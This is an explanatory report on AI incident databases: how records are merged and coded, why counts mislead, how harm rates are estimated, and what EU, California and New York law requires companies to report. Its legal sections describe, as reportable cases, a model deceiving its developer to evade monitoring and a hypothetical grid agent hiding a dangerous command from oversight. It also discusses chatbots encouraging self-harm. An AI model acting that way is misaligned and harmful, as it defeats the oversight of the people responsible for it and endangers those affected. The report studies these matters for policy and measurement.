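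Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three collections in September. They removed items from the OECD monitor in which AI had not contributed to any harm, and grouped records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The two collections with human editors supplied 2,872 of these. The other 6,129, more than two-thirds of the total, came from the OECD monitor, which sorts reports automatically. In March, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and Rizinski (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, had used 9,705 entries from the same three sources. The sources kept growing between the two studies, so the lower figure in September presumably reflects stricter screening and merging. A total such as 9,000 AI incidents therefore means little without the rules used to screen and merge the records.

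### Coding an incident

Researchers have to classify each entry before they can count entries by kind of harm. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three schemes in use: the MIT classification of risks by cause and domain, and two designed for incidents.

CSET's harm framework classifies harms by whether they are tangible or intangible, and by whether they have occurred or only might occur. Tangible harm requires observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly, and often depends on social norms. In the bankruptcy case, any fees that the other side paid its lawyers to deal with the errors would be a tangible financial loss, while any damage to confidence in the court would be intangible. Paeth and colleagues report that coders disagreed less as CSET refined its definitions and examples, but some disagreement remained, partly because coders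 brought different cultural and personal experience to the task. Intangible harms were particularly difficult to classify because it is often impossible to tell whether one occurred or only could have.

Coders use the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme to identify the technical causes of an incident. The coder records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong, and marks each answer as known or potential. For the motion, the goal might be drafting legal text, the method a language model and the failure a hallucination. If the press reports did not describe the tool, the coder could mark the method and failure as potential. The coder also explains each answer and saves the passage that supports it, so that someone else can check it.

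This scheme works well for malfunctions but badly for misuse. When a fraudster's deepfake harms people, the software has worked as intended, so there is no technical failure to record. This problem is growing because systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, according to MIT.

Both schemes also depend on volunteers or paid experts having time to read the reports. By 2024, coders had applied CSET's scheme to 214 of the more than 750 incidents and the other scheme to 188.

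### Can language models do the coding?

The MIT AI Incident Tracker avoids this bottleneck by having a language model code every entry in the AI Incident Database. Its results have appeared in *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report, so the quality of the codes matters. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test.

The researchers picked ten incidents, one from each of the seven MIT risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports separately and coded them under five schemes, using no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each rating. Eight models coded the same incidents using the same instructions, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the agreed ones.

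For the two schemes with ordered levels, they measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases that one rater put at level $i$ and the other at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A disagreement of three levels, such as 1 versus 4, counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one level.

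The two reviewers' agreement on the severity of harm had a kappa of 0.31, meaning that their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. Kappa was 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. Kappa can be low when most ratings are the same, which may have happened with severity, because each incident was rated for ten types of harm and few incidents cause all ten. Even so, severity ratings with such low agreement are a poor basis for charting severe incidents over time.

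The models did about as well as the reviewers on most schemes:

| Scheme | Human ratings per reviewer | Models' results with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 100 | Several matched or beat human agreement |
| Cause | 30 | All eight comfortably beat it |
| Risk domain | 10 | Most were close to it |
| Risk subdomain | 10 | The best fell just short, by about one incident |
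| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Far below it; four models did worse than chance |

The researchers then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions for the EU risk level. They tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded human agreement on all five schemes. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average when it coded an incident three times. The least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 69%.

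Ten incidents are too few to support firm conclusions. On three of the schemes, changing a single answer moves the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points. If a model gets eight out of ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. The 100 severity ratings add less information than 100 independent ratings would, because they all come from the same ten stories.

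The improvement after the revision is even weaker evidence, because the researchers wrote the clarifications after seeing the mistakes on these ten incidents and then tested them on the same ten. Some of the gain may come from fitting the instructions to the sample. The researchers plan to check future versions on held-back incidents.

The comparison with humans also slightly favors the models. Two reviewers who each make some errors will disagree fairly often, but discussion removes some of those errors from their final answer. A model exactly as accurate as one reviewer could therefore agree with the final answer more often than the reviewers had agreed with each other.

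A larger test gives more reason for confidence about some codes. Allmendinger and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label the type of risk, who suffered the harm, where it arose and which organisations were involved, but not how severe it was. On 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed with a human coder's with a kappa of 0.92. Language models can probably be trusted to sort incidents by type if people keep checking samples. Nobody has yet shown that either models or people can reliably judge from press reports how bad an incident was.

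### What the incident studies found

CSET examined incidents in the AI Incident Database and identified six mechanisms by which AI use had led to harm. Two of them, integration harms and failures of human oversight, concern how people fit a system into their work and supervise it, so a check on the model alone could easily miss them. CSET also found many harms from single-purpose systems, and concluded that the risk of harm had so far correlated "only weakly" with a model's capabilities. It used this conclusion to criticise policies that single out models by the computing power behind them.

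The examples show that a simple system can do serious damage. The claim about correlation is harder to support with incident records, because the number of incidents depends on how widely people use each kind of system as well as on how dangerous it is. The records also cover only past incidents, so they provide little evidence about models with abilities that no earlier system had.

Li and colleagues also examined who was harmed in their 499 generative AI incidents. Most of the harm fell on third parties, meaning people or organisations that had not deliberately used the system. The most common category was harm to autonomy, such as impersonation, and in all but one case it fell on third parties. Hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to users, while third parties were mostly harmed by what somebody had chosen to do with the system. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens a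 normal check on risky behaviour, since the people who benefit from generative AI bear little of the risk.

An earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* by De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues (2024), reached the opposite result. It used language models to code 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues, it found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting directly with the system, and that most harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to produce something that hurts a stranger. They cite separate research on speech generators, which also found that most harms fell on people other than the user.

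That explanation is plausible, but the definition of "interacting" may also explain some of the disagreement. The nurse whose application a hiring tool rejected did not choose to use the tool, so Li and colleagues would class her as a third party. A coder with a looser definition could say that she interacted with it by sending in her CV. Older kinds of AI often make decisions about people in this way, so the definition could change how many cases are classified. Having both teams code the same 100 incidents would show how much of the disagreement comes from their coding.

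In the largest of these studies, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They coded each incident by hand for the harm to the individual child, the wider harm to society and the one failure most directly involved.

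The most common individual harms were to dignity and identity, with 475 incidents, and to psychological health, with 409. Sexualised depictions accounted for 316. In one case, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn photographs of girls in their classes into fake nudes, and passed them around. The girls had never used the app, so age checks or warnings meant to keep its users safe would not have protected them.

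Jiao and colleagues traced 779 incidents to how people or organisations deployed and governed a system, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical failures and 59 to the handling of private data. They conclude that testing models alone cannot anticipate most of the documented harm to children.

Coders agreed only moderately on these causes, scoring 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, so Jiao and colleagues call the results provisional. The coders had most trouble telling a breach of social norms from a breach of regulations, and improper use from malicious use. In both cases, the two causes seem to belong to the same broad group, so the totals for the four groups may be more reliable than the score suggests.

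The teams at CSET, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Texas all found that much of the harm comes from how people use and manage AI. Their agreement should be treated with caution, because their sources overlap and depend heavily on public reporting. A reporter can find out much more easily that an app let 13-year-olds in than that a model had poor training data, so a coder who reads only the article will tend to blame what the reporter could see.

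### What never reaches a database

Most harms probably go unrecorded. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that global reporting covers "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms", and not every published story is submitted to the database. Some people and companies have reasons to keep quiet. Li and colleagues mention employees and students who use generative AI without permission, and companies that find faults in their own products during testing.

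The three collections rely mainly on English-language sources, according to Jiao and colleagues, and a recent batch of entries in the AI Incident Database shows how much this can miss. After seeing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards through earlier stories. Of the 25 political incidents that the database added between May and July 2026, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. Kosovo may have had no more political deepfakes than its neighbours, whose local papers nobody had searched in the same way.

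Harms that develop slowly are also likely to be missing. Jiao and colleagues expect undercounts of children's dependence on chatbots and of subtle persuasion of children, which build up in private. They also point out that their data include no child's own account, because every incident came through a journalist, a lawyer, a regulator or a company.

Statistical evidence can also fall outside the definition. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a study that finds a disparity between groups is an "issue", not an incident, unless it identifies particular events. If researchers proved that a hiring tool rejects 15% of qualified applicants, their study would not count as an incident, but a news story about one rejected nurse could. For many kinds of discrimination, the incident count therefore excludes the strongest evidence.

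In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), the OECD sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and is careful to describe changes in each theme's share as patterns of media coverage.

### One family or nine million faces

Each entry also adds one to the total, however many victims it covers. In Incident 1478, scammers sent a family in Deltona, Florida, AI-generated images of their missing dog and asked for money for a vet. In Incident 1585, automated moderation on the messaging platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. The OECD monitor has a single entry for a face-search company that left more than nine million facial images open to the public.

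The number of entries depends partly on how editors split or merge events. A similar scam involving another lost dog, Hazel, has its own entry because it happened to a different couple in a different city. If the editors had applied that approach to Discord, the database would have gained 8,000 entries in a day, five times as many as it had collected in its whole history. To avoid this, the guide lets editors treat a bounded series of events as one incident and advises against separate entries for every post or target in a campaign. That is sensible for a library of cases, where 8,000 near-identical entries would be useless, but it makes the total a poor measure of how many people AI has harmed.

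A separate field for the number of people affected would help, but press reports often leave that number out, and "more than nine million images" is not a count of people harmed.

### What a single record can establish

None of this matters much if the question is only whether a kind of harm can happen. The motion of 9 April, for example, shows that invented citations can get past professional checks at a leading law firm in a major case.

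The database records allegations without establishing whether they are true. How much an entry proves depends on the reports attached to it, so it is worth reading them before citing an incident as proof. A court filing with fabricated quotations is itself the evidence. Incident 1492, by contrast, concerns a "purportedly" AI-enabled targeting system that was "reportedly" implicated in a strike on an Iranian school, and both words mark unconfirmed claims.

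A good record can also show how a harm came about, which is often more useful than knowing how frequent it is. In 2025 an AI system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues describe the model's error as ordinary and attribute the severity of the harm to the school's procedure, which didn't require anyone to confirm the alert before armed officers responded. Schools with similar systems can learn from this case to have a person check the image before anyone calls the police.

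## Estimating rates of harm from incident counts

The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports 149 AI incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites these figures as evidence that documented harm is accelerating and that deployment is outpacing safety work. That could be right, but the counts could also have risen while AI systems became safer, if far more people used them and journalists took more interest. Daniel Atherton, the database editor, told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of the rise.

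### The count identity

Three quantities determine how many incidents end up in a record:

$$\text{recorded incidents}=\text{exposure}\times\text{harm rate}\times\text{reporting rate}$$

The harm rate is the share of opportunities for harm that end in harm, and the reporting rate is the share of harms that enter the record. The equation is true by definition, as long as every record describes one real harm. Here is an invented example:

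| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the system | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Harms | 100 | 250 |
| Reporting rate | 2% | 4% |
| Recorded incidents | 2 | 10 |

Recorded incidents rise fivefold, although the risk of harm per use halves. The number of harms still rises from 100 to 250, so a regulator concerned with the total has reason to act. Someone deciding whether to use the system would care more about the lower risk per use.

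Knowing the exposure isn't enough to recover that rate. Dividing recorded incidents by uses gives the harm rate multiplied by the reporting rate. Here the result is two per million uses in both years, even though one of those rates halved and the other doubled.

Aviation's death rate can be measured well because airlines know how far they fly and a fatal airliner crash is very hard to hide. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. For most uses of AI, outsiders don't know how much the systems are used or what share of incidents is reported.

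### Self-driving cars in California

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and the number of miles the cars drove each year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used the collision reports to check 75 media-reported vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025.

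The two series barely move together. From January 2019, when the comparison starts, the database has zero to four incidents a month, while the state has up to 22 collisions. The correlation is 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting one series relative to the other by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raises the correlation to at most 0.199, which is not statistically significant.

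Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from the way public health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from no evidence of harm, through rare occurrence and rapid expansion, to harm that is "endemic" (common and stable) and finally to harm that is rare because safeguards work. The database and the state's reports gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.062. (The paper puts the shared period at 85 months, though the dates it gives span 74.)

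Part of this mismatch may have nothing to do with journalists. The database includes some incidents from outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervising, which the state's reports don't cover. Its monthly count never exceeds four, so it also varies a good deal by chance. Still, the comparison is evidence that the reporting rate isn't roughly constant. If it were, we would expect the database's count to rise and fall with the number of collisions much more than it does.

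Abraham and colleagues then divided incidents by miles driven for the four years for which they had mileage data, December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was flat, and the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They suggest that the incident count reflects growth in driving rather than growing danger. But the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least this strong would have appeared about 27% of the time. The incidents in this calculation also appear to be the ones drawn from news reports, so the fall could equally reflect less news coverage or safer driving.

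The researchers argue that people who know the industry can get more information from the same records than a statistical model can. They picked out three events from the reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Two of these events matched important changes in the series. This is a weak test, because the researchers already knew what had happened to the companies. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, although harm rates are meant to be used to check that assumption.

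A better estimate takes its count of harms from mandatory reports too. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used crash reports to the US road safety regulator. These reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that self-driving cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. On these figures, the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4.

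The mileage for 2025 is partly guesswork. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up from Waymo's published totals, using the average of Waymo's share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using either share alone gives a rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, still lower than in 2024, so the rate probably fell. The estimate does not measure how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles.

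### Deepfakes

Nobody has to report how many deepfakes they make, so Abraham and colleagues needed a stand-in for exposure when they studied 296 deepfake incidents recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. They added up the stars for eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing website where users can "star" a project, much like bookmarking it. Each star lost half its weight every two years. They also adjusted for public attention, using the number of Google searches for "deepfake".

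The adjusted series jumps in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents began rising sharply, and stays 0.43 standard deviations above its baseline for the next 43 months. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop and FaceFusion, but this looks doubtful because both tools came out in 2023, after the jump.

The jump remained when Abraham and colleagues shortened the half-life of a star to 12 or 6 months and varied several other settings. None of these checks can show whether the number of GitHub stars rises in proportion to the number of deepfakes. One person who downloads a tool can make 10,000 images, and people who use a commercial app may never have heard of GitHub. Abraham and colleagues accept that the series describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use. The adjustment for searches may also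 remove part of a real increase, because people search for deepfakes more when deepfakes are hurting more people.

Even naming the final phase took some judgement. Under the full six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 counts as "endemic mitigated", meaning that safeguards are containing the harm. Abraham and colleagues call it "endemic unmitigated" in their main results because no intervention has been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. Their label may well be the better description, but the data were not enough to decide between the two, and a regulator would respond very differently to each.

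### Chatbots and conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid vague questions such as "are chatbots becoming more dangerous?" by making the analyst fill in four parts before counting anything. For chatbots and self-harm, the parts are:

- Subject: conversations between people in the United States and chatbots.
- Opportunity: the person seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
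- Risk event: the chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.
- Timeframe: one calendar year, comparing 2024 with 2025.

The harm they count is therefore a bad reply, whether or not anybody was injured afterwards.

Incident databases were little help in answering this question. The researchers used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The model estimated that those 12 incidents included between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, because some entries described whole groups of users. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases were left after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

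OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is over a million people a week, as Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reported. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since many of these people would presumably have had the same thoughts without it.

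The estimate takes three steps. First, Mengesha and colleagues worked out how many people in the United States use chatbots each week. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% of them were American. The researchers then used shares of web traffic to scale up these figures to include other chatbots, which gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

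Next, they assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. That gives an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. This estimate counts each user as one conversation, although some people have several in a week and some conversations last longer than a week.

Finally, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the replies were bad. They put the share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI introduced newer models. This gives about 2.4 million harmful replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harm rates are

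$$\frac{2.4}{4}=60\%\quad\text{in 2024,}\qquad\frac{4}{12}\approx33\%\quad\text{in 2025.}$$

The rate falls by about 44%, while total harm grows by two-thirds. (The paper prints the ratio between the two rates as 3/1.7, but it should be 1.7/3.) Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" because exposure rises but the harm rate falls. They use "escalating" when both rise, "concentrating" when exposure falls but the harm rate rises, and "receding" when both fall.

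Applying the same assumptions month by month, with steady growth in users, gives roughly 650,000 harmful replies in July 2025 and 130,000 in December, about as many as in January 2024. On these assumptions, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024 but had dropped steeply by the end of the year, a change the annual totals don't show. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses changes of direction within a period.

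### How firm is the self-harm result?

To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm total could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5. They repeatedly drew possible values at random and classified each draw. The final weights were 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

These weights are easy to misread as probabilities. The inputs imply that the harm rate fell by more than about 5% in some 82% of the draws, and rose by more than that in some 14%. The method then makes a deduction for disagreement between the draws. It computes a confidence score for each trend, which for the harm rate is

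$$c=\left|P(\text{rise})-P(\text{fall})\right|\approx\left|0.14-0.82\right|\approx0.68$$

and multiplies the two scores together. Since exposure rose in almost every draw, its score is close to 1, and the product is about 0.68. The named categories share that much of the weight, and the rest becomes "unclassifiable".

The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but here they are linked, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated each harm total by multiplying the exposure by the share of bad replies. If they have the number of users wrong, both totals are wrong by a similar proportion and the rate hardly changes, so the rate depends almost entirely on the 60%, 20% and 8% figures.

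Those percentages come from tests on conversations that OpenAI described as challenging. Chatbots probably do better in ordinary conversations, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million could be far too high. The two later figures are close to the published results in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which reports that the share of acceptable replies about suicide rose from 77% to 91%. The 60% is less certain, because OpenAI gave some results only as a graph or as relative changes, and none for models before GPT-4o.

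According to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*, clinicians who reviewed difficult cases found 52% fewer problematic answers than with GPT-4o. That is a smaller improvement than the assumed 87% fall, from 60% to 8%. If the share of bad replies had dropped by only 52% from August 2025, the rate for the whole year would be about 43% instead of 33%. The result would be similar if ChatGPT had improved as much as assumed but no other chatbot had improved at all, and the direction of the finding would be the same in both cases.

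This result could reverse if the gap between tests and real use grew. Lawsuits over suicides have often involved conversations of thousands of messages, and this estimate counts such a conversation the same as a short exchange. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations, which suggests the company saw a weakness there. If long conversations became more common in 2025, the true harm rate could have risen while test scores improved. The same could have happened if more teenagers moved to companion apps. Character.AI, the largest companion app, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users between the two years, and the estimate assumes its replies were as good as ChatGPT's.

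### Choosing a denominator

Exposure is easy to define for cars, where most people would accept miles driven, but in medicine there are several reasonable definitions. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, suggests three: every output a model produces, every clinical decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active.

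Suppose a hospital adds software that checks patients' records continuously. These invented figures show what could happen to the rates:

| | First year | Second year | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 12 | 18 | |
| Model outputs | 2 million (6 harms per million) | 10 million (1.8 per million) | Down 70% |
| AI-assisted decisions | 60,000 (2 per 10,000) | 90,000 (2 per 10,000) | None |
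| Encounters involving AI | 20,000 (6 per 10,000) | 22,000 (8.2 per 10,000) | Up 36% |

The software has become safer, stayed the same or become more dangerous depending on the row, and all the rows are correct. A developer might want the first row, but a patient about to go into hospital would want the last, because she doesn't benefit from thousands of extra outputs that nobody reads.

In practice, people will often divide incident counts by whichever measure of AI use they can get. Santoro considers encounters the easiest to estimate from existing data, although that measure counts a trivial use of AI the same as a decisive one. Hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their electronic records flagged them, but most records don't. Similarly, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but calculating a harm rate for hiring requires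 the number of individual decisions AI shapes, which nobody knows.

The denominator makes a large difference for AI as a whole, too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage for the most advanced systems. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures on content and accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic acted on. The usage index combines numbers of users, messages, computation and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew 3.8-fold and usage 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. It also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the sources.

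Individual pairs of sources produced very different estimates. Incidents in the database per dollar of business spending on AI models fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level by 2025. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell only to 87.5% of their 2024 level by 2025. The second comparison covers one year instead of two, but that explains only part of the gap. Spending is a poor measure of opportunities for harm because it depends on prices as well as on use.

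Trout and colleagues caution that their conclusion is directional. They suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported, and that this outweighs the effect of greater media attention. If so, part of the 80% fall reflects a lower reporting rate, and the true improvement in safety is smaller. Dropping one source at a time does not remove a bias that affects several of them.

### Deliberate attacks

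Exposure to fraud is much harder to estimate than exposure to a faulty product, because fraudsters choose whom to target, don't announce each attempt and have no reason to report failures. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and on deepfake investment scams, but couldn't classify either.

The data on cyberattacks came from Verizon, a telecoms company that collects reports of security incidents. Confirmed breaches at financial and insurance firms of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300 from one year to the next, but breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50. The fall may be mostly noise, since the organisations that supply Verizon's data change every year. The larger problem is that the records probably leave out most failed attacks, which firms deal with themselves. About 87% of the recorded incidents at large firms were successful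 breaches in the first year, and 96% in the second, so the records can't be used to work out how often attacks succeed.

For scams, they used investment fraud complaints to the FBI, which rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, though victims may not know whether a scammer used it. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or consumer body. The easiest denominator is the 249 million American adults who use the internet, but that number hardly changes, so dividing by it barely alters the trend. The ideal denominator would be the number of people scammers approached.

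Even with that number, the result could mislead. Suppose AI lets a scammer contact ten times as many people, and the share who fall for the scam halves. The number of victims rises fivefold, but the method would label the scam "mitigating" because exposure is up and the harm rate is down. Mengesha and colleagues think that exposure to deepfake scams is probably growing faster than harm, and say this would suggest that people are learning to recognise them. The same pattern would appear if attempts had become so easy that scammers stopped choosing their targets carefully. For deliberate attacks, the total number of victims is probably a better guide than the rate.

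### AI news as a denominator

The OECD has compared the number of incidents in its monitor with the number of all AI-related events that the monitor detects in the news, a denominator that is always available. In a conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents is rising but has stayed stable relative to those events.

Comparing reported incidents with other reported AI events removes one source of error, which is change in the amount of news coverage. If newspapers double their coverage of AI, reports of both should roughly double, and the ratio between them shouldn't change. A rising incident count with a stable ratio is therefore good evidence against treating the count alone as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous.

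The ratio of AI incidents to all AI events in the news is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. Suppose a monitor finds 200 incidents among 10,000 AI events in one year, and 600 among 30,000 a few years later. The ratio is 2% both times. Assuming the reporting rate stayed the same, the harm rate per use fell by 70% if people used AI ten times as much in the later year, but rose by 50% if they used it only twice as much. The volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI, because it also depends on share prices, product launches and what politicians say about AI. A year with fewer product launches could raise the ratio even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

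Using the ratio also requires assuming that journalists' interest in harms grows at the same rate as their interest in AI generally. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news outlets emphasise social, economic and environmental risks, and give less attention to risks from the way people interact with AI, such as unhealthy reliance on chatbots. Coverage also varied by country. A ratio that combines all these subjects could stay level while one kind of harm became much more common and journalists lost interest in another.

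The way the monitor selects events could also change the ratio. It receives only events that include AI concepts, so a story about a harmful automated decision could be missed if the reporter no longer thought the AI worth mentioning. This may happen more often as AI becomes an ordinary part of software. The ratio is a reasonable measure of the share of AI news that concerns harm, and it has changed little.

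## Reports and disclosures required by law

A database built from news reports can't include incidents that no journalist heard about. The law can narrow this gap by requiring companies to report incidents, since they have the logs and often hear complaints first. California's collision reports for self-driving cars, for example, include many crashes that never made the news. But companies only have to report what the law defines as an incident, and lawmakers have set a high threshold for what counts as an AI incident.

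### What the EU, California and New York require

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents". The definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers incidents and malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The clause on rights is broad enough that a provider could have to report a hiring tool that illegally marked down women, even though nobody was physically hurt.

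California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or altering or stealing them, results in death or injury.
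- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. Only the fourth category of incident can occur without any harm. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), late amendments limited some of the categories to actual harm and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million.

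New York's RAISE Act originally set its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce the rules.

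| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Deadline | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours for most incidents |
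| Who receives the report | Market surveillance authorities | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | State regulators |
| Status in December 2026 | Delayed along with the high-risk duties | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, so a slow internal investigation could delay the report. The deadline may therefore be less strict than it looks next to California's. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

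The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until those dates.

The public will see very little of what companies report. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers report only to the authorities. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year. Researchers may learn from it how many incidents the state reviewed, but not which models were involved. New York modelled its amended law on California's, so individual reports will probably stay confidential there too.

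The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is voluntary and meant as a shared benchmark for countries and industries. It uses the OECD's general definition of an incident, which requires actual harm but not serious harm, so a minor injury would count under the framework but not under Article 73.

### A near miss on the power grid

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to help manage its grid. The agent issues a command that would cut power to a hospital. An engineer notices and cancels the command seconds before it takes effect, so the hospital keeps its power and nobody is hurt.

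In the EU, the agent would probably be high-risk because it helps run critical infrastructure, so any duty to report would fall on its provider. But there was no disruption, so there was no serious incident to report. Even a ten-minute blackout might not count as one, because the disruption has to be irreversible.

In California, any duty to report would fall on the developer of the underlying model. There were no deaths, injuries or catastrophe, so only the clause on deception could apply. The developer would have to report the event if the agent had hidden the command from the developer's monitoring and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the agent had deceived only the electricity company's engineers, the clause would not seem to apply, because it mentions only deception of the developer. The result would be the same in New York from January.

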